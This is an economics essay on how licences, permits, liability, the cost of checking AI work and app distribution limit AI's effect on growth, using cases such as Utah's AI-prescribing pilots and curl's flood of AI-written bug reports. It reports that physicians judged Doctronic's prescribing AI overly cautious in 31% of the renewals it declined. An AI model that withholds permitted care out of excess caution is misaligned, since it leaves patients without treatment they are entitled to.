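In 2024, 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*. The figure was 30.5% in management and professional jobs, which account for about three fifths of the 35 million licence holders. Licences are therefore most common in the kind of work that AI is getting good at. Some tasks in these jobs don't require a licence, however. For example, a nurse needs one to give an injection but not to plan the week's shifts.

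In 2016, Morris Kleiner and colleagues compared American states that let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision with states that didn't. They found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, but found no sign that the rules reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums. The saving from looser rules was modest, partly because check-ups still required a paid nurse.

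Utah is testing whether AI can do part of a doctor's job. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Most of the prescribing pilots only renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting its AI diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription from a short list of creams and gels.

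| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew some psychiatric medicines | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams |
| Physician approves each prescription first | 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | Soon after each renewal | Next 1,000 requests | Daily, in a stage of 500 patients |
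| Physician checks a sample | At random | Monthly | Weekly |

The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state itself describes stricter review at the start, with two physicians approving each prescription, but says monthly sampling is allowed at the end. None of the AIs may prescribe controlled substances. Nolla's AI must also refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

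Physician review can cost more than companies charge for the service. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, as Medical Economics (2026) reported, and Nolla's plans start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, checking every prescription costs $7.50 per prescription, while checking one in ten costs an average of 75 cents. Until the state lets the companies review only a sample, they may have to lose money or charge more.

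The early results explain why that is taking time. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second usually didn't, so at least one of them approved 97%. Physicians also thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. After seven months, physicians were still signing off on each renewal.

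Legion's AI has to match the reviewing physician more than 98% of the time in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's AI would have failed that test, although it covers a much broader list of medicines. Physicians also disagree with each other, so a very high threshold partly measures how consistent the reviewers are.

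A few hundred cases also can't rule out rare harms. If 250 prescriptions cause no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot could still benefit patients, because someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment has a higher risk of a stroke.

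In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had heard about Doctronic's agreement only after the state made it. They wanted people with medical training to review every proposal in advance, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had done so, and refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. The state has since given the board a larger role. New proposals now go to a joint working group, which should catch more problems but adds a step for companies.

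Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA approval. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Relying on this is risky for a company because the agency could change its mind.

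### Legal advice from software

American states also ban people without a licence from practising law, which usually includes advising someone about their own case. Arizona and Utah loosened their rules in 2020, as LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) describes. Arizona allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms, but kept the ban on unlicensed practice. Utah's programme could waive both the ownership rule and the ban on unlicensed practice, so it could let software give legal advice.

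In Thomson Reuters' *AI impacts unauthorized practice of law*, Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, explains that the courts judged such services by whether they were better than no help at all. That standard favours AI much more than a comparison with a good lawyer would. A program that answers 85% of questions correctly may be very useful to a tenant who would otherwise face eviction alone, but it could leave the tenant worse off if it gets the deadline for replying to the court wrong.

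The rules do protect people from untested products. The American company DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the company never checked whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case. But the commission used consumer-protection law, which applies to software whether or not a state requires a licence.

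It is unsettled whether the licensing rules cover chatbots. Berman reports in *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* that the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, claiming that ChatGPT practises law without a licence. Nippon says it had to respond to dozens of court filings by a woman who used ChatGPT to try to reopen a case she had already settled. One lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters argues that AI can't break the rule against unlicensed practice, because it isn't a person.

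Courts could change the definition. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology* suggests permitting vetted AI tools or testing them under supervision, among other options. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), committee members thought the court was interested in exempting some AI. In September, the committee still had to work out which legal technology to regulate.

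### Seventeen years for a power line

SunZia is a 550-mile transmission line designed to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and started building it in 2023. They needed federal approval because part of the route crosses public land. For large projects, such approval usually requires an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, revises the document and then makes its decision.

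The White House Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. They took 4.5 years on average, and the median was 3.5 years. Agencies spent about 58% of the time producing the draft, 32% getting from the draft to the final version and 10% reaching a decision. Opponents can then sue. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, studied cases that reached an appeals court between 2013 and 2022. These ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency issued its permit, and agencies won about 80% of them.

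AI can draft much of a statement and sort the public's comments. Nobody has measured how much of the process is desk work, but suppose it takes half the time before the draft appears, and AI does it instantly. That saves 1.3 years:

| Period | Length in years | Share that AI saves |
|---|---|---|
| Average environmental review | 4.5 | 29% |
| Review followed by a lawsuit and an appeal | 8.7 | 15% |
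| SunZia, from proposal to construction | 17 | 8% |

The other half of the drafting time goes on work such as meetings and field surveys. A biologist counting nesting birds, for example, has to wait for the nesting season. The direct saving in money is even smaller. The US Department of Energy paid contractors an average of $6.6 million per statement between 2003 and 2012, according to the Government Accountability Office. At that cost, free drafting would save about 0.06% of the $11 billion SunZia raised for the line and its wind farms.

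Changing the law can save far more time than drafting environmental impact statements faster. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years and 150 pages for these statements, and the median for those finished in 2024 was about 2.2 years. In 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures meant to complete statements for some energy projects in about 28 days. It approved a uranium mine in Utah after a shorter type of review that took 11 days.

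Such speed leaves little time to discover problems. During SunZia's long review, the military warned that the towers would interfere with tests at the White Sands Missile Range, and the developers eventually changed the route. New Mexico's regulators rejected the project in 2018, and opponents sued after construction began. Better documents may help to win such disputes, but someone still has to decide them.

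AI also helps people who oppose projects. Objector, a British service launched in 2025, reads planning applications and writes objections for £45, which previously required a consultant or a lot of spare time. If 1,000 residents each send a different letter and an official spends ten minutes on each, reading them takes about four working weeks. Planning offices can use AI to group the letters by argument, which would save much of this time. But an AI that has read every planning rule is likely to find some new and valid arguments, and each may require another study. Some of these objections will improve projects, since residents who couldn't afford a consultant may have noticed a real danger.

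### What computers left unchanged

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argues that such obstacles could prevent AI from raising growth much. He goes through the economy by sector and asks whether computers, the internet and smartphones removed the main obstacle in each. In housing, the main obstacle is restrictions on land use. In energy, it is the years of permits, opposition and lawsuits before anyone can build. Rules on train crews, a ban on supersonic flight over land and very expensive public works hold back transport. In health, he blames slow adoption and the cost of clinical trials. He expects media companies, which face few such restrictions, to use AI heavily, but they make up only about 2% of world output.

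American productivity growth has been weak since 2005 despite the smartphone, as Dourado's argument would predict, but this is weaker evidence about what caused the slowdown. EIG cites research by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who found that federal regulation alone can't explain why the American economy has become less dynamic. Their study covers only federal rules, so local land-use rules could still matter a great deal.

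Later events have mostly supported Dourado on housing. When he wrote, estate agents in the United States were still taking nearly 6% of most sale prices, although buyers could find homes online. The industry changed its commission rules only in 2024, when a lawsuit forced it to. Supersonic flight is a partial counterexample, because technology weakened the main reason for the ban on flying faster than sound over land, but changing the rule still took a political decision. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

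A reply in the online discussion *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggests that growth could come from elsewhere even if all these sectors stagnate. Computers have so far done little thinking compared with people, but on current trends they could be doing most of it this century. That would resemble a huge increase in population, and the chip industry has plenty of room to grow. Such growth would increase output, but people would still need homes, electricity and medical care, and more chips are a poor substitute for these. The reply also mentions driverless cars, a better objection because the AI takes over the physical job as well as the thinking.

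### Driverless cars in four cities

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has dealt with very different laws in different places:

| City | When the law allowed cars without a driver | When Waymo began charging for driverless rides |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | September 2017 | March 2025 |
| Phoenix | March 2018 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | April 2018 for tests, with further permits for paid rides | August 2023 |
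| New York | Not by February 2026 | Not by February 2026 |

San Francisco got the service 34 months after Phoenix, but permits explain only part of the gap. Waymo didn't start carrying its own employees there without a safety driver until March 2022, 17 months after the Phoenix launch. Hills, fog and dense traffic make San Francisco harder to drive in. Waymo did more testing during the remaining 17 months and spent the last eight waiting for the state to approve paid rides. The legal delay was therefore probably between eight and 17 months, though it could have been somewhat longer if the rules discouraged Waymo from preparing earlier.

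Austin shows that legal permission achieves little until the technology and money are ready. Texas allowed driverless cars seven and a half years before Waymo opened in Austin. A rival, Cruise, started there in late 2022, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis two years later, after spending more than $10 billion. Ford and Volkswagen had already given up on a joint venture, Argo AI. In New York, by contrast, the law is the obstacle. The state required a person behind the wheel, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless services outside New York City.

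Legal permission also doesn't guarantee lower fares. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber. Waymo had few cars and many people who wanted to try them, so it didn't need to compete on price.

Both strict and loose rules have led to deaths or put lives at risk. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which had invited companies to test there with very little oversight. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, partly because the company had withheld information about the accident. A state that required no permit would have found it harder to get the cars off the road.

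Keeping safe cars off the road also does harm. In a study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the distance was too short to measure the effect on deaths reliably, since human drivers would cause fewer than one death on average over that distance. But if the figure is roughly right, a year's delay in a large city causes many injuries that nobody will blame on the regulator.

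### Who pays for a mistake

Prescribing software can't pay damages, so the law has to hold a person or company liable. In Utah, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even after the AI starts deciding alone. Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes, according to Drug Topics (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

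A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of simpler software in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger got about C$800, which was enough to give the airline a reason to check its chatbot but not to switch it off.

A large award can have a much stronger effect. In 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver. In a car with no driver, much more of the blame could fall on the company.

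This makes companies cautious even where they need no permit. If an AI would prevent ten injuries and cause one, the company may have to pay for the injury it causes without earning anything from those it prevents. It may then keep a person in the process mainly to share the blame, which brings back the cost the AI was supposed to remove. But weakening liability would weaken the incentive to prevent errors, especially the rare ones a trial of a few hundred patients can't detect. Liability can't replace permits entirely, because a small company that causes a disaster may go bankrupt before it pays. Utah therefore requires companies to insure themselves or prove they can cover claims.

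### Can companies go somewhere easier?

Optimists such as Binder expect competition to weaken restrictions, because places that allow AI and robots will outproduce places that don't. The argument is most convincing for factories. A battery company can ship its cells to customers anywhere, so it can compare sites in several countries and take its jobs and taxes to the place that approves it first. In 2024 the US Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review, largely because it wanted them built in America rather than Asia.

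Even factories aren't completely mobile. Tesla already had a plant in Shanghai, but it wanted to make cars close to its European customers. It waited until March 2022 for final approval of its plant near Berlin, more than two years after announcing it, and could build much of the plant under provisional permits in the meantime.

Software crosses state lines more easily, because someone in a strict state can open the same chatbot as someone in a permissive one. Regulators can more easily block professional services built on it. Arizona has approved more than 150 applications from non-lawyers to start law firms, according to The Washington Times (2026). Washington's bar association has approved a similar pilot, but California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have responded with new restrictions. Established firms have a reason to ask for these restrictions. EIG cites Italian evidence that market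 leaders are much more likely than smaller rivals to have political connections, and much less likely to innovate.

Competition is weakest for housing. Someone who works in San Francisco can't live in a cheap flat in Houston, and homeowners who vote against new buildings often gain from the shortage. A 2023 state review found that San Francisco took an average of 523 days to approve a housing project and another 605 to issue its building permits. Some residents leave for cheaper cities, which slowly puts pressure on politicians. California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its environmental review law in 2025, 55 years after passing the law.

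Medical care is also local. Nolla's AI can treat an adult in Utah but not a patient across the border in Idaho, and a stroke patient has no time to look for a state with better rules. Permissive places can therefore influence strict ones mainly by producing evidence. Texas and Wyoming have programmes similar to Utah's, and Doctronic has already talked to regulators in Arizona. If the pilots go well, other states may copy them even without losing patients to Utah, but a serious injury could just as easily persuade them to wait.

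## Does cheap work still need someone to vouch for it?

Liability determines who pays after a mistake, but a customer first has to decide whether to rely on the work. Suppose the battery company wants a report on whether a supplier's materials are safe, and several consultants offer to write one. The company can't easily judge the reports because it lacks the expertise, which is why it needs to buy one.

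The economist George Akerlof described the danger in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the reports on sale are worth $1,500 to a company, the other half are worth nothing, and the company can't tell them apart. It will pay at most $750 for one. Careful consultants who spend $1,000 on each report lose money at that price and leave the market, so only the worthless reports remain. Ali applies this to start-ups in *AI Moved the Advantage to Proof*. AI lets an unproven company put together a polished website, pitch and product, so customers can now learn very little from polish.

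Buyers can protect themselves by relying on the seller's reputation, asking for a guarantee or checking the work. Each takes time or money, so trust is an input to production, much like steel and labour. The *verification cost* is the time or money needed to find out whether a piece of work is correct and safe to rely on.

### The $10 report

Suppose a report costs $1,000 to write and $300 to check, and AI cuts the cost of writing to $10.

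| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $10 |
| Checking | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $1,300 | $310 |
| Checking as a share of the total | 23% | 97% |

Writing a report is now 100 times cheaper, but a checked report is only 4.2 times cheaper. Making the writing free would cut the remaining cost of a checked report by just 3%, while halving the cost of checking would cut it by 48%.

The table assumes that every report is good. If the buyer has to throw some away, each good report costs $310 divided by the share that pass. That is $620 if half pass and $1,240 if a quarter do. If fewer than about 24% pass, a good report costs more than it did before AI, assuming that all the old ones passed.

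Buyers can also skip the check. If 5% of reports contain a serious error and a check catches 90% of those, checking is worth $300 only when an error would cost more than about $6,700. Checking therefore makes sense for a report on battery fires but not for a summary of trade news.

### A theory built on checking

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the limit on growth is people's capacity to check what machines have done. The paper compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing gets cheaper. The cost of checking it is

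wage × time until the result is known / experience.

A programmer finds out in seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Someone who vouches for it is responsible all that time, even if reading the proposal took an hour. Experienced checkers can spot trouble sooner, but they charge more, and hiring them makes checking more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

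A company can safely hand a task to AI if the AI is cheaper than a person and checking its work costs less than the company is willing to spend. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies still have a reason to automate them if someone else will bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues expect such tasks to become more common, partly because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine jobs that AI is taking over.

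The mechanism is plausible, but several assumptions are stronger than they look. In the model, only checked work adds to output and unchecked work can waste resources, but in practice an unchecked report that is right 95% of the time is often worth having. The paper also counts any check a machine can do, such as an automated software test, as ordinary production. The verification that remains is therefore scarce almost by definition, and the theory gives no way to estimate how much of it there is.

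The paper also describes the value of AI's work as strictly capped by society's capacity to check it, which its formula doesn't imply. The formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between human judgement and routine work, at 1, so output can grow without limit as long as some fixed share of AI's tasks stays cheap enough to check. Checking puts a strict limit on output only if that share keeps shrinking as AI grows, or if σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general.

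Even where a check is worthwhile for the company, the employee may not bother. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. The paper's default numbers give these results for a task that costs the worker two units of effort by hand:

| | Right answers | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
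|---|---|---|---|
| Does it by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Uses AI, doesn't check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI, checks well | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at spotting the AI's errors leaves both worker and employer better off, whereas one who is bad at it saves effort by not checking and leaves the employer worse off than without AI. The switch from working by hand to relying on AI can be sudden. In this example, a poor checker does the task by hand if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort and otherwise leaves it entirely to the AI. The example uses illustrative numbers, but it shows how a company can lose from AI even when its staff behave sensibly.

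### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The economist Michael Spence pointed out in 1973 that people can show their quality with a signal that is hard to fake. A carefully tailored job application used to be such a signal, because it took effort that a weak or uninterested applicant was less likely to make.

Two research teams have tested how AI affected this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how well each application for a coding job fitted the advertisement. Before language models spread, a score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. The score also predicted who would finish the job. After language models spread, employers gave the score much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

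Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with the signal removed. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers still gained very slightly, because freelancers competed on price instead and wages fell by 5%. The total loss was only about 1% of the market's value, although it would probably be larger in jobs where a bad hire does more damage.

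Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids made on Freelancer.com around April 2023, when the site launched its own AI tool for writing cover letters. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the freelancer's reputation score rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the site's tool may not be the only cause of these changes.

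Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages during the following five months. Employers seem to have relied on track records instead, which is harder on newcomers. They may not find the best people this way either. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else visible on a freelancer's profile explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

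### More submissions than anyone can check

Employers can ignore most applications, but a journal editor or a software security team has to look at every submission in case it is important.

In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues examined 6,957 papers sent to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help edit. The journal received 42% more papers in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years, and heavily AI-written papers accounted for nearly all of the increase. The abstracts also became harder to read, at least by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Editors rejected almost all of the papers written largely by AI, so the extra volume took up their time without adding much to the journal.

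Small journals may be under more strain. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions in early 2026 were up 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Some of that difference could be chance, since journals with an unusually quiet 2025 would tend to recover anyway.

The best-documented flood of AI-written submissions hit curl, a free data-transfer program that many other programs rely on. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 because so many were AI-written nonsense. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the nonsense had almost disappeared. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, nearly all written with AI's help, and 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before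 AI. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

Better reports still didn't ease the team's workload, because good ones also take time to check. By May, Stenberg was saying that more than one arrived each day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). As an experiment, the project refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly its best decision in a long while. The backlog he feared didn't appear, and the project received seven reports in the first week of August, one of them a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). But the pressure returned, and since 26 October the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly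 more time to exploit them.

At a 15% success rate, the team has to examine six or seven reports to find one vulnerability. It can't stop examining them, because some of the vulnerabilities are serious. In September, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's scanning tool reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. The report included a program that reproduced the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg now asks everyone who reports a vulnerability to include such a program, ideally with a proposed fix. This moves much of the work of verification from a few overworked volunteers to the people sending the reports.

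Other schemes have cut back. Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for large companies, saw submissions more than quadruple over three weeks in March, most of them wrong or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which has paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting submissions, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. The pause also ended rewards at the software project Node.js, which had no budget of its own, according to Node.js' *Discontinuing Security Bug Bounties*.

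As with the grid's interconnection queue, a deposit could discourage guesswork, especially if the project refunded it for honest reports. But it would also keep out some capable people with no money.

### The same work with a different label

Some customers rate work lower just because AI made it, however good it is. To measure this, researchers show people identical work and change only what they say about its origin. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants. Readers who believed AI was involved enjoyed the same text less, and presenting the AI as a human's collaborator didn't reliably help. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people judged identical advertising slogans less creative and less persuasive when the label named AI as the author. *Is This Book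 AI-Generated?* (2026) cites another 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust.

The penalty isn't universal. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling political messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. People may care who wrote a story because they value the author's effort, but care less who wrote an argument.

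The loss of trust also seems to depend more on whether people are told that AI was used than on the work itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust when readers weren't told that AI had rewritten posts. Readers could even find a post more credible when the AI had added new material that nobody had checked. Sellers who admit using AI therefore lose trust that they could have kept by hiding it. After curl added a form asking people whether they had used AI for their reports, they admitted it in three or four and then stopped, according to LWN.

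People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to how they use it. A survey of 47 countries published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. About two thirds of employees who used it at work said they had relied on its answers without checking them. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it.

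Search behaviour suggests the same. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in 2025. Ali reports that when an AI summary appeared, people clicked on a source it cited only 1% of the time. Many of the questions were probably too trivial to be worth checking, such as a film's running time. But the result means that the low trust people report in surveys won't necessarily slow the use of AI. Low trust is more likely to matter for large purchases, where a nervous buyer can demand proof.

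### What insurers will cover

A buyer doesn't have to check work that comes with a guarantee, provided the guarantor can afford to pay if the work is faulty. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete increasingly on such guarantees, selling results with a promise of compensation instead of just software. They also expect a few large firms to dominate, because a small one can't credibly promise to cover a large loss.

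The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when an AI tool performs markedly worse than it did at the start. A chatbot whose accuracy dropped from 95% to 85% might qualify, but a single wrong answer would not. Insurance of this kind depends on someone first measuring the tool's error rate.

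Other insurers are moving to limit their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had already sought approval for their own exclusions.

Their main worry is that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year because of an AI error. Their combined losses average $1 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, the total will nearly always be between $0.8 million and $1.2 million, and an insurer can easily set a price. If the companies all use the same model and one fault would hit them all, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the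 bad year.

### Why mathematics is different

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales and a team rewrote the proof in a form that a computer could check. They finished in 2014.

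Software called a proof assistant does this kind of checking. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called the kernel confirms that each one follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A false step fails whether the author is a professor or an unreliable AI. Mathematicians have to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine closely.

Translating the proof was the most laborious part for Hales's team. AI can now do much of that translation as well as produce proofs, so both proving and checking take much less human work. That helps explain why mathematicians could accept AI's results so quickly in 2026. A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since a computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong one. But this leaves much less to read, because the statement may be a page long when the proof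 runs to hundreds.

Few other products have agreed rules for what counts as correct, and software has them only in part. A test program can show that curl fails, but people have to decide whether the failure matters. Stenberg complains that AI keeps finding failures in strange combinations of settings that nobody would ever use. The battery company's report is even less like mathematics. If the data about the materials are wrong, flawless reasoning can't show that a cell won't catch fire, so someone has to test the cells.

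### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If a second AI could check the $10 report for $5, the total would fall from $310 to $15. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how similar the two AIs are. Say 10% of reports contain a serious error, and the checker normally catches 90% of errors. If the two AIs' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of reports still contain a serious error after the check. If half the errors come from a misconception both AIs share, the checker misses all of those, and 5.5% of reports still contain one. The buyer can't tell which case applies, because the reports look equally well checked in both.

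*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. Accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human graders also disagreed with each other.

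One defence is to look for contradictions, for example by asking the same question in different words. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions to calculate the minimum number of errors that models share, without needing the right answers. But consistent errors produce no contradictions, so this check misses them.

AI checkers may also focus on the wrong things. Gartenberg and colleagues found that AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* paid more attention to theory and less to data than human reviews did. An editor who relied on them could miss the flaws in a badly designed study with an elegant argument. Human reviewers also have shared blind spots and get tired, so it is useful to compare AI checkers with the checks that people actually carry out.

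A track record could cut the cost more safely. If people check 300 reports from one AI and find no errors, its true error rate is probably below 1%. Those checks cost $90,000. If a company that needs 10,000 reports then checks only one in ten of the rest, it pays about $48 per report, including the early checks, which is more than $15 but far less than $310. But when the developer replaces the AI with a new version, the old record is weaker evidence, and the company may have to repeat some of the 300 checks.

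This suits work that is plentiful, repetitive and quick to check, such as sorting invoices. The battery company may need only 20 safety reports a year, each about a different material, and some faults take years to appear. It would never collect 300 comparable results, so it will probably keep paying an expert $300 to check each one.

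## When anyone can make a product, who finds customers?

A safe, well-made product earns nothing until customers hear about it. Suppose the battery company also wants to sell an app that tells drivers the cheapest time to charge their cars. With AI, it can write the app in a week, but so can a thousand other people, and most drivers will try only one or two.

*Distribution* means everything that gets a product to its customers, including advertising, sales staff and a high app store ranking. Cheaper production can make distribution scarcer, because AI creates more products without giving people more time to use them. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) cites figures showing that the average smartphone owner uses about 10 apps a day and 30 a month. Those numbers have been stable for years, although the number of apps has kept growing.

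Established firms already have their customers' accounts and payment details, and those customers are used to their products. When Apple adds a feature to the iPhone's software, everyone who updates gets it without looking for it, while an independent developer has to win users one at a time. Copying a market leader doesn't seem to help, since Jamison and Yu (2026) found that apps that closely resemble the most popular ones get fewer downloads. A large firm's entry can sometimes help small developers, though. Sales of similar apps rose when Apple released an app but fell when Google did.

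### Ten times as many products

Catovic, who works for a software company, combines several well-known economic ideas into a simple model. If people have A hours of attention and B equally good new products compete for it, each product gets

A / (B + z)

hours. Here z is the pull of everything people already use, expressed as an equivalent number of new products.

Let A be one million hours. If there are no older products, z is zero and 1,000 new products get 1,000 hours each. With 10,000 products, each gets 100 hours, and total use stays the same.

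New products can take attention from older ones, so the attention each new product gets falls more slowly than their number rises. Suppose older products together draw as much attention as 9,000 new ones would (z = 9,000). The first 1,000 new products then get 100 hours each, or 10% of all attention. With 10,000 new products, each gets 53 hours, and together they get 53% of all attention. So if new products are as good as before and people can find them, a large increase in their number should raise their share of total use.

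In the model, people also keep launching products until the average one just covers its costs. Suppose an app costs $45,000 to write and $5,000 to advertise. If AI cuts the writing cost to $500, the total falls from $50,000 to $5,500. If there are no older products to compete with, the market then supports about nine times as many apps, each earning about a ninth as much. Advertising rises from 10% of the total cost to 91%. Customers get more choice, but the average developer makes no more profit than before.

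Popularity makes the results more unequal. In Catovic's model, a product with x users attracts new ones in proportion to x^α. Suppose two equally good charging apps have 900 and 100 users. If α is 1, the larger app gets 90% of new users and keeps its lead. If α is 2, it gets nearly 99% and soon has almost the whole market. If α is 0.5, it gets 75% and the smaller app catches up.

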